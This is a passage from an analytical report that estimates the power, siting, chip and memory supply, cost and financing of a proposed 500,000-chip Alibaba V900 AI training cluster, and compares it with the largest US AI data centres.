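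Alibaba did not disclose the V900's power draw at the launch, as 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”* noted, and does not seem to have done so since. The nearest official figure is the 3,500-watt limit for each compute module in the AL64 server. If every module held one V900 and ran at that limit, 500,000 chips would draw 1.75 GW, excluding cooling. That estimate is probably much too high, because a server's limit usually leaves room for later chips, and a module may hold more than one chip.

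Existing supernodes are a better guide. In the Tom's Hardware comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's machines, Huawei's 384-chip supernode draws about 559 kilowatts (kW), or 1.5 kW per chip. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 draws about 145 kW, or 2 kW per chip. These totals include the processors, switches and links around the AI chips. The V900's estimated speed lies between the speeds of those two chips, so 1 to 2 kW per chip is a reasonable range. At 1.5 kW:

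IT power: 500,000 × 1.5 kW = 750 megawatts (MW)

With cooling and losses: 750 MW × 1.2 = 900 MW

IT power covers only the computing equipment. The factor of 1.2 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by its IT power. Alibaba claims a PUE of at most 1.10 with liquid cooling and 1.15 with air cooling for its newest data centres, according to 赵 (2026), *工期只需100天！阿里云“全模块化”搭建数据中心*. But operators normally state PUE as a yearly average, and cooling takes more power on hot days, so 1.2 is a safer figure for planning a grid connection.

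| IT power per chip | IT power of the cluster | Total at a PUE of 1.1 | Total at a PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 0.50 GW | 0.55 GW | 0.60 GW |
| 1.5 kW | 0.75 GW | 0.83 GW | 0.90 GW |
| 2 kW | 1.00 GW | 1.10 GW | 1.20 GW |

### How much of Alibaba's capacity is that?

Goldman Sachs and other analysts put Alibaba Cloud's current capacity at about 4 to 6 GW, according to 钛媒体. One V900 cluster would use 10% to 30% of that, and 3% to 6% of the 20 GW Alibaba is aiming for by 2032.

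Goldman reportedly expects Alibaba to add 1 to 2 GW a year through its own sites, partnerships and leases. At that rate, the cluster would take up five to eleven months of new capacity. Starting from Goldman's estimate of 5 to 6 GW, Alibaba would reach only 11 to 18 GW by the end of 2032. Reaching 20 GW by then would require an average of about 2.4 GW a year, which is faster than Goldman expects. However, Wu said at Apsara that a global shortage of data-centre supplies was limiting growth.

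The total is also a poor guide to whether Alibaba could power one huge cluster, because its capacity is spread across many places. Alibaba Cloud has 105 availability zones (groups of data centres with their own power supply) in 32 regions. If 5.5 GW were divided equally among them, each zone would have about 52 MW, enough for some 29,000 V900s. The real distribution is uneven, so some zones have more, but most of the power already runs other servers.

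The pattern is the same across China. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 24 GW of capacity across over 1,000 facilities. That is about 27 times the power the cluster would need, but the average facility could supply less than 3% of that need.

### What Alibaba builds in Ulanqab

Ulanqab is one of Alibaba Cloud's five very large data centres. It has older buildings and ones built to Alibaba's newest design, CUBE 5.0, which houses the M890 supernodes.

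Yicai visited one of the older buildings, which needs 12 MW. It has 14 diesel generators, including one spare, and enough batteries to run the whole building for 15 minutes. The generators should take over about a minute after a power cut, and the remaining battery time lets staff start them by hand if they fail to start automatically. Staff said the building had not had a power cut since 2018. The V900 cluster would need 75 buildings of this size, and more than a thousand generators if Alibaba gave them all the same backup. A training cluster might manage with less, since it can resume from a checkpoint.

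Yicai reported that a rack in a conventional cloud data centre draws 10 to 15 kW on average, while AI racks are quickly moving towards 100 kW. An AL64 machine with 64 V900s at 1.5 kW each would draw 96 kW, and the full cluster would have about 7,800 such machines.

Delivering that much power is easier at a high voltage. A 100 kW rack needs 2,000 amperes at 50 volts but only 250 at 400 volts. The heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so the same cable would lose 1/64 as much heat at the higher voltage. CUBE 5.0 uses high-voltage direct current and needs almost half as many transformers as the previous design. For its older buildings, Alibaba had already developed a power system called Panama, which wastes less electricity because it converts between alternating and direct current fewer times.

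Cooling a 100 kW rack with air alone is difficult, because air carries little heat for its volume. CUBE 5.0 can switch between air and liquid cooling. 潮新闻's *算力产业“下沉”，五线小城站上AI风口* (2026) describes a system that China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, is about to start using in Zhongwei. Thin tubes carry a glycol solution past the hottest chips, and air cools the rest. The heat then goes to rooftop coolers, which use outside air in winter and water in summer.

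CUBE 5.0 is also faster to build. Factories install the power, cooling, security, control and fire-protection equipment in containers and test it, and cranes then stack the containers on site. Alibaba says 90% of these systems now come as modules, up from 30% in earlier designs. The process takes up to 100 days: 30 for factory production and site preparation, 50 for installation and 20 for testing. Conventional construction takes 6 to 12 months in China. Alibaba also says the design cuts construction costs by more than 10%, and it plans to at least double its module production capacity this year.

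But the 100 days start once the shell is finished or the containers are stacked, and end before the servers arrive, Zhao reported. They don't include building a substation or a power line. Other companies have built as fast as Alibaba. China Mobile finished one custom building in Zhongwei in 86 days with prefabricated parts, and two others in 147 days.

Wang Zhaoyang, the head of Alibaba's data centres, said in 东方财富网's *阿里云缩短工期 100天造一座数据中心* (2026) that CUBE 5.0 can support at least three generations of chips, or ten years of use. If so, Alibaba could put V900s in halls built for the M890, provided the grid connection is large enough.

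### Cheap power in the west

Wang said the main reason to build in Ulanqab is the price of electricity, about 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to 凤凰网. Yicai gave a range of 0.32 to 0.35 yuan. The city belongs to the western Inner Mongolia grid, which is independent of China's two national grid companies, and it has strong wind and plenty of sun. The average temperature is 4.3°C, so outside air can cool AI servers for nearly ten months a year, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026).

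A cluster drawing 0.9 GW all year would use 7.9 billion kWh, which would cost 2.6 billion yuan at Ulanqab's price of 0.33 yuan per kWh. 潮新闻 says that Zhongwei's price of 0.36 yuan is roughly half the eastern price, which implies about 0.72 yuan in eastern provinces. Putting the cluster in Ulanqab instead of the east would therefore save about 3 billion yuan a year.

Wang gave the example of saving 5 billion yuan a year for "the same machine room". At the same price gap, saving that much would require a constant load of about 1.5 GW, more than a hundred times that of the building Yicai visited. He may have meant everything Alibaba runs in Ulanqab, which would mean the company already has more than a gigawatt there, but one loose remark is weak evidence for that.

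About 90% of the electricity Alibaba uses in Ulanqab is renewable, compared with 73.6% across all its self-built data centres in China in the last financial year. Wind farms near the city generate the equivalent of 3,000 to 3,600 hours at full power each year. Supplying 7.9 billion kWh a year from wind alone would take about 2.4 GW of turbines, which would still produce too little on calm days. A training cluster runs day and night, so it needs batteries or other power stations on the grid even if its annual renewable share is high.

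The cluster's demand would also vary. Wang said that changing computing loads, combined with changing renewable output, were a problem for the grid. If each V900 and its equipment used half as much power while waiting for training to resume after a failure, the load would suddenly drop by 375 MW and then return, possibly every few minutes. Batteries or deliberate extra computation could smooth these swings, at some cost.

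National policy favours such sites. Under the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (东数西算) programme, China is moving computing from its crowded eastern provinces to western ones with spare land and energy. New data centres in the programme's hubs must get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources and have a PUE below 1.2, 潮新闻 reported. Alibaba's figures for Ulanqab meet both requirements. At the end of 2025, western provinces had about 60% of the AI computing power in the eight national hubs, according to a Moody's report cited by Yicai.

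Wang expects larger training clusters to move even further west over the next three to five years, while inference moves back east, closer to users. A 500,000-chip cluster used mainly for training would therefore fit in the west, but if it were used mainly for inference, there would be less reason to build it there or to put all the chips in one place.

Water could be a constraint. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) raised the question of whether drought-prone Ulanqab has enough water for the data-centre boom. A data centre with a low PUE can still use a lot of water, because cooling by evaporating water can save electricity.

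### Zhongwei as an alternative

Alibaba has also tested CUBE 5.0 in Zhongwei. The city is in Ningxia, the only Chinese region that exports more electricity than it uses, Yicai reported. In May 2026, four power lines began carrying electricity directly from nearby solar farms to Zhongwei's data centres. This power costs 0.36 yuan per kWh, about 25% less than grid power.

A gigawatt cluster would still be a very large addition. Zhongwei has about 408,000 "standard racks", which Chinese statistics count as 2.5 kW each, for a total of about 1 GW. The V900 cluster would need nearly as much power as all the racks in the city. On the middle estimate, its peak would be about 670,000 petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second), more than twice Zhongwei's reported total of 283,100. Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops in August, though local governments may count operations in different number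 formats.

Grid companies are preparing for more demand. A Xinhua photo report from September shows a 330-kilovolt substation under construction near one of the city's main data-centre areas to supply new computing loads. Such substations commonly handle several hundred megawatts, the scale the cluster would need. The report does not connect the substation with Alibaba.

### The nearest thing to a gigawatt site

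The closest match is the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, built by the Chinese energy company Envision. Its planned IT power is up to 800 MW, according to *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026). At 1.5 kW per chip, that would be enough for about 530,000 V900s.

Envision completed the first 120 MW within a year, enough for 80,000 V900s. When Tan and colleagues visited in September, the rest of the campus was still a construction site. At one phase a year, reaching 750 MW would take more than six years, so a cluster of this size would need several phases under construction at once. Labour seems to be available, with nearly 30,000 people working on 22 data-centre projects in the surrounding zone.

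Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) gives much larger figures from Envision, with 2 GW of planned capacity and room for a million GPUs. Cooling can't explain the difference, because 800 MW of IT power would need less than 1 GW in total at a PUE of 1.2. The 2 GW may include later expansion. A million GPUs would also fit 2 GW better than 800 MW, which would leave only 0.8 kW for each chip and its share of the servers.

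It is unclear whether Alibaba could use Galaxy. Envision is building all four phases for two internet companies, which Tan and colleagues do not name. Even if Alibaba is one of them, it would have to share the campus. An equal split would give it 400 MW, enough for about 270,000 V900s.

### What would splitting the cluster cost?

Alibaba could divide the chips among several buildings or cities so that no single site would need a gigawatt. The table shows how long data would take to travel between them. The first three rows include only the delay in the fibre. The Beijing figure is half the 4.2-millisecond round trip that 东方财富网 reported, and the last row assumes the same delay per kilometre.

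| Distance | Delay in one direction |
|---|---|
| 20 metres, inside a supernode | 0.1 microseconds |
| 500 metres, between neighbouring buildings | 2.5 microseconds |
| 2 kilometres, across a large campus | 10 microseconds |
| 350 kilometres, Ulanqab to Beijing | 2,100 microseconds |
| About 800 kilometres, Ulanqab to Zhongwei | about 4,700 microseconds |

Each supernode has to stay in one building, because even 500 metres of fibre would add a delay many times the M890's limit of 0.15 microseconds. But separate supernodes could be in different buildings on one campus. They mostly exchange gradients, which takes hundreds of milliseconds per step, so another 10 microseconds per message would hardly matter. Latency across such a campus would exceed the 6 microseconds Alibaba gives for its new network, unless that figure is an average.

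Exchanging data between cities partway through a layer is impractical. In the earlier example, the chips spend 3.3 milliseconds on a layer's arithmetic and exchange results twice. Between Ulanqab and Beijing, the two exchanges would add at least 4.2 milliseconds, so the chips would be idle more than half the time.

Averaging gradients between cities is possible, but it requires a lot of bandwidth. If half the copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model are in Ulanqab and half are in Zhongwei, each city can first average its own gradients and then send the 20-terabyte result to the other. Sending it in one second would take 160 Tbps in each direction. With a tenth of that bandwidth, the exchange would take 10 seconds, about nine times as long as the arithmetic in the earlier example.

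Alibaba could reduce this traffic by letting the two groups train separately for a while before merging their models. If the groups exchanged 20 terabytes only once every 100 steps, the slower link would add about 9% to the training time. But the two models would diverge between merges, which might make the final model worse. The operator of a "wide-area supernode" spanning several cities would have to choose between buying more bandwidth and synchronising less often.

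## Can Alibaba get enough chips, and pay for them?

A full cluster would need nearly as many V900s as the total number of Zhenwu chips T-Head had shipped by the spring of 2026. Alibaba could probably afford them, since the cluster would cost a roughly estimated 135 to 180 billion yuan ($20 to $27 billion), less than analysts expect the company to spend in a year. Getting the chips looks harder, because US export controls block access to the best foreign factories and memory, and China can make only a limited number of advanced chips.

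### How many chips does T-Head make?

T-Head first published its total of 560,000 chips in May 2026, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance*. ChinaTechNews still reported that figure in September, though the true number was probably higher by then. The number of customers rose from more than 400 in May to more than 650 by early August, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026).

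The total covers several generations of chips, so it doesn't show yearly output. Wu expects "significant growth" in annual shipments, ChinaTechNews reported, citing Reuters. But 500,000 V900s would take more to produce than the last 560,000 chips. They would need 108 petabytes of memory, while the earlier chips would hold 54 petabytes if all of them were 810Es, with 96 GB each.

T-Head would also have limited time. It plans a new chip every year, and the May roadmap put the V900's successor, the J900, in the third quarter of 2028. To fill the cluster before then, starting in January 2027, T-Head would have to set aside about 28,000 V900s a month for 18 months. If it made 500,000 a year and put half of them into the cluster, filling it would take until the end of 2028. Alibaba could add J900s to the same cluster, but in a single training run the older chips would slow down the newer ones unless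 the older ones were given less work.

Other customers want the chips too. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* reported that more than 400 outside customers used Zhenwu chips in May, but did not say how the 560,000 chips were split between them and Alibaba. In November, Wu said T-Head's best chips will go mainly to developing Alibaba's own models and to its closest partners, according to Yicai Global. For inference, Alibaba will buy more chips from other companies, including Chinese ones. This would free V900s for a large training cluster, although some would still go to partners.

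### A schedule two quarters ahead of plan

The V900 is due two quarters earlier than T-Head planned in May. According to TechNode, Wu said on 20 August that the company's "second-generation" chip would tape out, meaning its finished design would go to the factory, and enter production in the second half of 2026. Wu probably meant the V900, because the M890 was already on sale. In September Alibaba brought mass production and sales forward to the first quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* (2026) noted that the November results confirmed the sales date.

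If tape-out came no earlier than July, T-Head has at most nine months to reach mass production by the end of March. An advanced chip typically spends about three months in the factory and then needs packaging and testing. Nine months is enough if the first version works. A serious fault would force T-Head to correct the design and wait for another batch, which could use up most of the two quarters it has gained.

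The first quarter is also only the start of production. *吴泳铭：平头哥三代GPU加速推进，正成为阿里全栈AI的支撑底座* (硬码科技派, 2026) reports that Wu said on the November earnings call that the supply chains for the V900 in 2027 and the J900 in 2028 were moving ahead and entering large-scale mass production. He gave only the years, so large volumes may come well after March. He also expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips only "after 2027".

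### Which factories could make the V900?

T-Head designs chips but does not manufacture them. US export controls largely prevent Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. The controls apply to factories outside the United States if they rely on US technology.

The US scores AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A 2023 rule set the main limit for data-centre chips at 4,800. In BF16, the estimates of the V900's speed from earlier give:

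Lowest estimate: 333 × 16 ≈ 5,300

Middle estimate: 1,332 × 16 ≈ 21,300

Even the lowest estimate is above the limit, so TSMC would almost certainly need a US licence to make the V900.

The main Chinese alternative is SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. ChinaTechNews described SMIC as short of capacity and said Bloomberg found it unclear whether Alibaba works with the company. Chinese factories can run the M890's manufacturing process, which suggests that the chip's manufacturer is Chinese but doesn't show which company it is.

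SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. It can still make fine circuits with older machines by exposing the same layer several times. But each extra exposure takes machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip, so SMIC processes fewer wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) and gets fewer working chips from each one.

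The number of V900 chips that fit on a wafer depends on the size of their silicon, which is unknown. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 dies (pieces of silicon) of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size a lithography machine can print. Large AI chips often combine two such dies in one package, which halves the number of chips per wafer.

| Dies per V900 | Share of dies that work | V900s per wafer | Wafers for 500,000 chips |
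|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 60% | about 20 | 26,000 |
| 2 | 30% | about 10 | 51,000 |

A production line handling 20,000 wafers a month would need three weeks to two and a half months to make the cluster's chips, if it made nothing else. A large factory could therefore supply the cluster, but Alibaba would have to win that capacity from other customers. SMIC also makes advanced chips for Huawei, whose Ascend 960DT is due in the same quarter as the V900.

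### The November export rule

Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit the day after the V900's launch, and the two governments had just agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. But two months later, the US Commerce Department's export control agency announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around US chip limits by using advanced chips remotely in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Alibaba published its results.

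Under the rule's main test, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over many small sites. Providers already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

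The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies. Wu told investors that the new controls would affect Alibaba's products and services next year, Sean reported. The controls do not stop a Chinese factory from making V900s, but if Alibaba loses access to Nvidia chips abroad, it will need more of its own, and fewer may be left for one huge cluster.

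The rule also affects manufacturing. Factories and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to do so. This makes little difference to the V900, which is such a chip. It could matter more for T-Head's switch chips, network cards and Yitian server processors, if any of them come from foreign factories.

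### Memory and optical parts

AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several memory dies stacked on top of one another beside the processor. TrendForce lists HBM for both the 810E and the M890, so the V900 probably uses it as well. The capacities suggest how:

810E: 96 GB = 6 × 16 GB

M890: 144 GB = 6 × 24 GB

V900: 216 GB = 6 × 36 GB

All three results are standard stack sizes. If the V900 has six 36 GB stacks, the cluster would need 3 million stacks. A stack of that size usually contains 12 memory dies, so the cluster would need 36 million dies in total.

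The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be a tighter limit than the supply of processors. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron have long dominated HBM production, and the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Alibaba could use stocks from before the restrictions, obtain a licensed supply or buy from a Chinese producer. But a Chinese producer would have to make tall stacks of memory chips in very large numbers, and other Chinese AI chip companies would want them too.

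Optical parts are less exposed to export controls, because Chinese companies are among the world's largest makers of optical modules. Based on the earlier estimate for one supernode, the cluster would need about 1.5 million near-packaged modules for its scale-up links and hundreds of thousands of other modules for the scale-out network. The near-packaged modules don't need signal-restoring processors, which mostly come from US companies. But Alibaba's version is new, and its suppliers have not yet made it on this scale.

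### More chips or better factories?

According to ChinaTechNews, Neil Shah, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint Research, said that using extra computing power to make up for the limits of its chips helps China stay strong locally. ChinaTechNews also reported his colleague Parv Sharma's view that closing the gap depends on improving China's chip factories as well as its designs.

A 500,000-chip cluster is a good example of Shah's approach. On the middle estimate, it would match about 107,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips in FP4. China has the land and electricity for a larger machine, and Chinese companies that can't buy Rubin don't need to match its efficiency to compete with one another.

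But this approach makes Sharma's concern more pressing. Alibaba would need almost five times as many chips as a company using Rubin, and about three and a half times as much memory. If the factories are already short of capacity, using more chips to make up for their slower speed puts more strain on the part of the supply chain that is hardest to expand. Shah's view explains why Alibaba would want to build the cluster, but Sharma's seems the better guide to when it could do so.

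Alibaba's own forecast also suggests that supply is the problem. Its AI cloud revenue grew 53% in the September quarter, but Wu expects it to grow only 30% to 45% next year. Sean attributes the slowdown to a lack of chips rather than customers. Wu expects growth to exceed 50% again in 2028, once T-Head is supplying more chips. Yicai Global places the recovery in the second half of that year.

### What would the cluster cost?

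Goldman Sachs offers a way to estimate the cost without knowing the V900's price. Adding 1 to 2 GW a year, as Goldman expects, would cost Alibaba 200 to 300 billion yuan a year, 叶 reported. Matching the lower figures with each other, and the higher ones likewise, gives:

Cost per gigawatt: 200 / 1 = 200 billion yuan, or 300 / 2 = 150 billion yuan

Cluster of 0.9 GW: 135 to 180 billion yuan

Per V900: 270,000 to 360,000 yuan, including its share of the buildings, power supply and network

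With the full range of 0.6 to 1.2 GW for the cluster's power, the cost would be 90 to 240 billion yuan.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Partners and landlords would bear part of the cost of the new capacity, so a gigawatt may cost more in total than Alibaba spends. But Alibaba doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin on chips from its own subsidiary. Each additional 100,000 yuan in the cost of a chip would add 50 billion yuan to the total.

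Component prices are also rising. Alibaba spent 60% more on equipment and buildings in the September quarter than a year earlier. It gave higher prices for chip components as one reason, along with faster expansion, more ordinary processors for AI agents and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

### Can Alibaba afford it?

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. It had spent 190 billion by the end of June 2026, and its capital spending in the next quarter was another 50.5 billion. If all of that counts towards the plan, about 140 billion is left. At the middle estimate, the cluster alone would cost nearly that much or more.

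| | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Estimated cost of the cluster | 135–180 |
| Alibaba's capital spending, April to June 2026 | 67.8 |
| Alibaba's capital spending, July to September 2026 | 50.5 |
| Left of the 380 billion plan after September | about 140 |
| August 2026 share sale | about 68 |
| Goldman's spending forecast, year to March 2028 | 243 |
| Citi's spending forecast, 2027 | 258 |

At the pace of the last two quarters, Alibaba's spending would reach 380 billion yuan between about April and June 2027, well before the three years end, so analysts had expected it to exceed the plan. After Apsara, Citi raised its spending forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2029 by 13%, 41% and 57%, to 258, 283 and 282 billion yuan. This implies that Citi had previously expected spending to fall to about 180 billion yuan by 2029. Citi also assumes that partners will share the investment.

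These forecasts may now be too high. In November Wu said Alibaba might lower its long-term computing target and its overall investment plan because of changing rules on computing around the world, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Even on the September forecasts, a cluster costing 135 to 180 billion yuan would take up half to three quarters of a year's spending. Alibaba could spread the cost over two years, but it also has to pay for ordinary cloud servers and chips that serve customers.

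Alibaba's profits don't cover its current spending. Net profit was 64.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, but much of it came from gains in the value of its investments, which brought in no cash. Its adjusted operating profit (EBITA) was 32.6 billion. E-commerce earned 38.9 billion and the cloud business 8.8 billion, while the division that develops Qwen and its apps lost 10.5 billion. Including capital spending, Alibaba spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it took in.

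The August share sale raised HK$80 billion, all of it for AI. That would cover either about two quarters of such outflows or 38% to 51% of the cluster's cost. Goldman considers Alibaba's spending plans manageable and expects the money to come from e-commerce profits, growing cloud profits, existing cash and new financing. Alibaba also plans to take T-Head public, Quartz reported, citing Bloomberg. Investors looking for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia could then pay for part of T-Head's expansion.

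Reports of the November call differ on when spending will peak. Yicai Global wrote that Alibaba was moving past its period of heaviest investment. 饶 reported that the heaviest investment would come in 2027 and the first half of 2028, with cash flow turning positive in the second half of 2028. 饶's version is more convincing because Sean gives the same date for positive cash flow, and heavy spending until then would explain the late date. The V900 would reach volume production during the 18 months that 饶 identifies as the peak.

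Wu has said that Alibaba can recover its investment in AI computing within three years. To do that with this cluster, it would have to earn 45 to 60 billion yuan a year after running costs. All of Alibaba's AI products had revenue of 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, a rate of about 72 billion a year, before costs. Alibaba could earn money directly by renting out the chips, but if it reserves the cluster for training Qwen, it would have to recover the cost through the finished models.

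## How does it compare with the largest US training clusters?

A full cluster of 500,000 V900s would have more chips than most of the largest US sites, but less computing power than five of them. On the middle estimate of 670,000 H100 equivalents, it would have less than half the computing power of Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The US sites are already running, while Alibaba's cluster would probably not be full before mid-2028.

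### Why chip counts mislead

About 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips have roughly the same computing power as 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200s. The Amazon chips were running in New Carlisle, Indiana, by October 2025 and equalled about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). The Nvidia chips made up the first phase of Colossus 2 and equalled 278,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

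Alibaba's own data centre in Zhangbei, near Beijing, is a more extreme case. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that it has 32,000 H100 equivalents and uses Nvidia H20 chips. An H20 has only 15% of an H100's peak speed, so the site must hold about 210,000 of them.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual conversion to H100 equivalents, which compares peak 8-bit speeds. The V900 estimate used 16-bit speeds, but the result is the same if the V900, like the H100, is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

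H100 equivalents measure only arithmetic and don't account for memory or the links between chips. They therefore understate the performance of a chip like the H20, which reads its memory faster than an H100 and generates text better than its rating of 15% of an H100 suggests.

The conversion also requires knowing which chips a building contains, and outsiders often have to guess. In November, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents. *AI data centers updates* (2026) shows that Epoch's estimate of the site's power hardly changed. The cut came from a new list of the site's chips, which has 83,600 H20s and far fewer of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Epoch's June figure for Zhangbei was about four times its current one.

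### The clusters side by side

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits, cooling equipment and company statements. About 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

In the table, "running" means that at least part of the site is in use, and the figures for running US sites cover only the part in use. Chip numbers marked "about" are the H100 equivalents divided by 2.53, because Epoch counts one Nvidia Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100s.

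| Cluster | AI chips | H100 equivalents | IT power | In operation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | about 580,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | since October 2025 | Running |
| Stargate Abilene | about 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | since September 2025 | Running |
| New Carlisle | over 1 million | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | since June 2025 | Running |
| Meta Prometheus | about 300,000 | 770,000 | 676 MW | since October 2025 | Running |
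| Fairwater Atlanta | about 300,000 | 769,000 | 636 MW | since October 2025 | Running |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | about 180,000 | 450,000 (June) | – | since April 2026 | Running |
| Lake Mariner (Anthropic's part) | 125,600 | 293,000 | 210 MW | since 2026 | Running |
| Meta Hyperion | – | 2,836,000 | 1,117 MW | end of 2028 | Under construction |
| Alibaba M890 | up to 100,000 | up to about 45,000 | not published | since August 2026 | Running, size unknown |
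| **Alibaba V900** | up to 500,000 | 670,000 (168,000 to 910,000) | 750 MW (500 to 1,000) | no date | Announced as a design limit |

The M890 figure uses the same assumptions as the middle estimate for the V900. It could range from 22,000 to 61,000 for a full 100,000 chips. Even the top of that range is 4% of Colossus 2.

### What stands behind the US figures

**Colossus 2** has the best-documented chip count because SpaceX had to describe the site in the filing for its stock-market listing. The filing lists 110,000 GB200s, then 110,000 of the newer GB300s, then at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI estimated that all of these were running by June, with 946 MW of IT power, which made Colossus 2 the largest site in operation in September. New Carlisle then overtook it for a time with 1,037 MW, but Colossus 2 is first again in Epoch's latest ranking, with 1,246 MW. That implies about 580,000 chips,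 which is already more than Alibaba's limit of 500,000, and each chip is almost twice as fast as the middle estimate for a V900. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,824,000 H100 equivalents in February 2027.

**Stargate Abilene**, in Texas, is part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme. The software company Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates a 1 November start for the other two, based on how long the earlier buildings took.

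**Anthropic**, which makes the Claude models, uses chips from several suppliers. The first 16 buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle site hold more than 1.1 million Trainium2 chips if they all use that chip, but the whole site has less computing power than Abilene. Lake Mariner contains Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's part of the site grew fivefold at the end of October, to 125,600 chips. Each of these TPUs equals about 2.3 H100s, so together they have almost as much computing power as New Carlisle had with 500,000 Trainium2s.

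**Microsoft** has two large Fairwater sites, which it shares with OpenAI. The Atlanta site is larger today, but Epoch expects the Wisconsin site to reach 2,263 MW in 2028, which would make it the largest in Epoch's November ranking of planned capacity.

**Meta's Prometheus**, in Ohio, occupies ordinary buildings and rows of weatherproof tents spread along an entire business park. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) gives 536,000 H100 equivalents for August, based partly on infrared drone footage that showed hot roof vents on four of six tents. The table's figure of 770,000 assumes that two gas power stations were fully running by 30 November, as planning documents had suggested.

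**Hyperion**, Meta's next site, is in Louisiana. Three of its nine buildings were complete in September, but the site also needs new power stations. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects that the site will reach 2,836,000 H100 equivalents when two gas plants open at the end of 2028, and 5,240,000 one year later.

### The V900 cluster against Abilene

Abilene is the best site for a detailed comparison, because one company uses all of it and Oracle has confirmed most of its power.

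Abilene: 403,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 1,019,000 H100 equivalents

V900 cluster: 500,000 chips × 1.35 ≈ 670,000 H100 equivalents

Ratio: 670,000 / 1,019,000 ≈ 66%

Alibaba's cluster would have about a quarter more chips than Abilene but about a third less computing power. Matching Abilene would take about 760,000 V900s, well above the design limit.

Both numbers could be wrong, so the table combines the five estimates of the V900's speed with Epoch's usual margin of error, assuming that estimates of computing power are off by the same factor as estimates of IT power. That margin is probably too wide for Abilene, because Epoch's figure for the first six buildings matches Oracle's.

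| 500,000 V900s | If Abilene has 728,000 | If Abilene has 1,019,000 | If Abilene has 1,427,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910,000 | 125% | 89% | 64% |
| 670,000 | 92% | 66% | 47% |
| 455,000 | 63% | 45% | 32% |
| 337,000 | 46% | 33% | 24% |
| 168,000 | 23% | 16% | 12% |

The V900 cluster is ahead in only one of the fifteen cases, the one that combines the highest estimate for Alibaba with the lowest for OpenAI.

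Most of the uncertainty comes from the V900. Suppose that its middle estimate could be too high by a factor of 2, and Epoch's figure for Abilene too low by a factor of 1.4. If the errors are independent, they combine through their logarithms:

√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.4)²) ≈ 0.77, and e^0.77 ≈ 2.2

Knowing Abilene's exact size would therefore reduce the downside uncertainty only from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 2. A published speed for the V900 would help much more.

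The two clusters are closer in memory, with about 106 petabytes at Abilene and 108 in the V900 cluster. Abilene's total comes from 186 GB on each older Blackwell chip and 288 GB on each newer one. They could therefore hold about the same number of copies of a model, though Abilene would train them faster.

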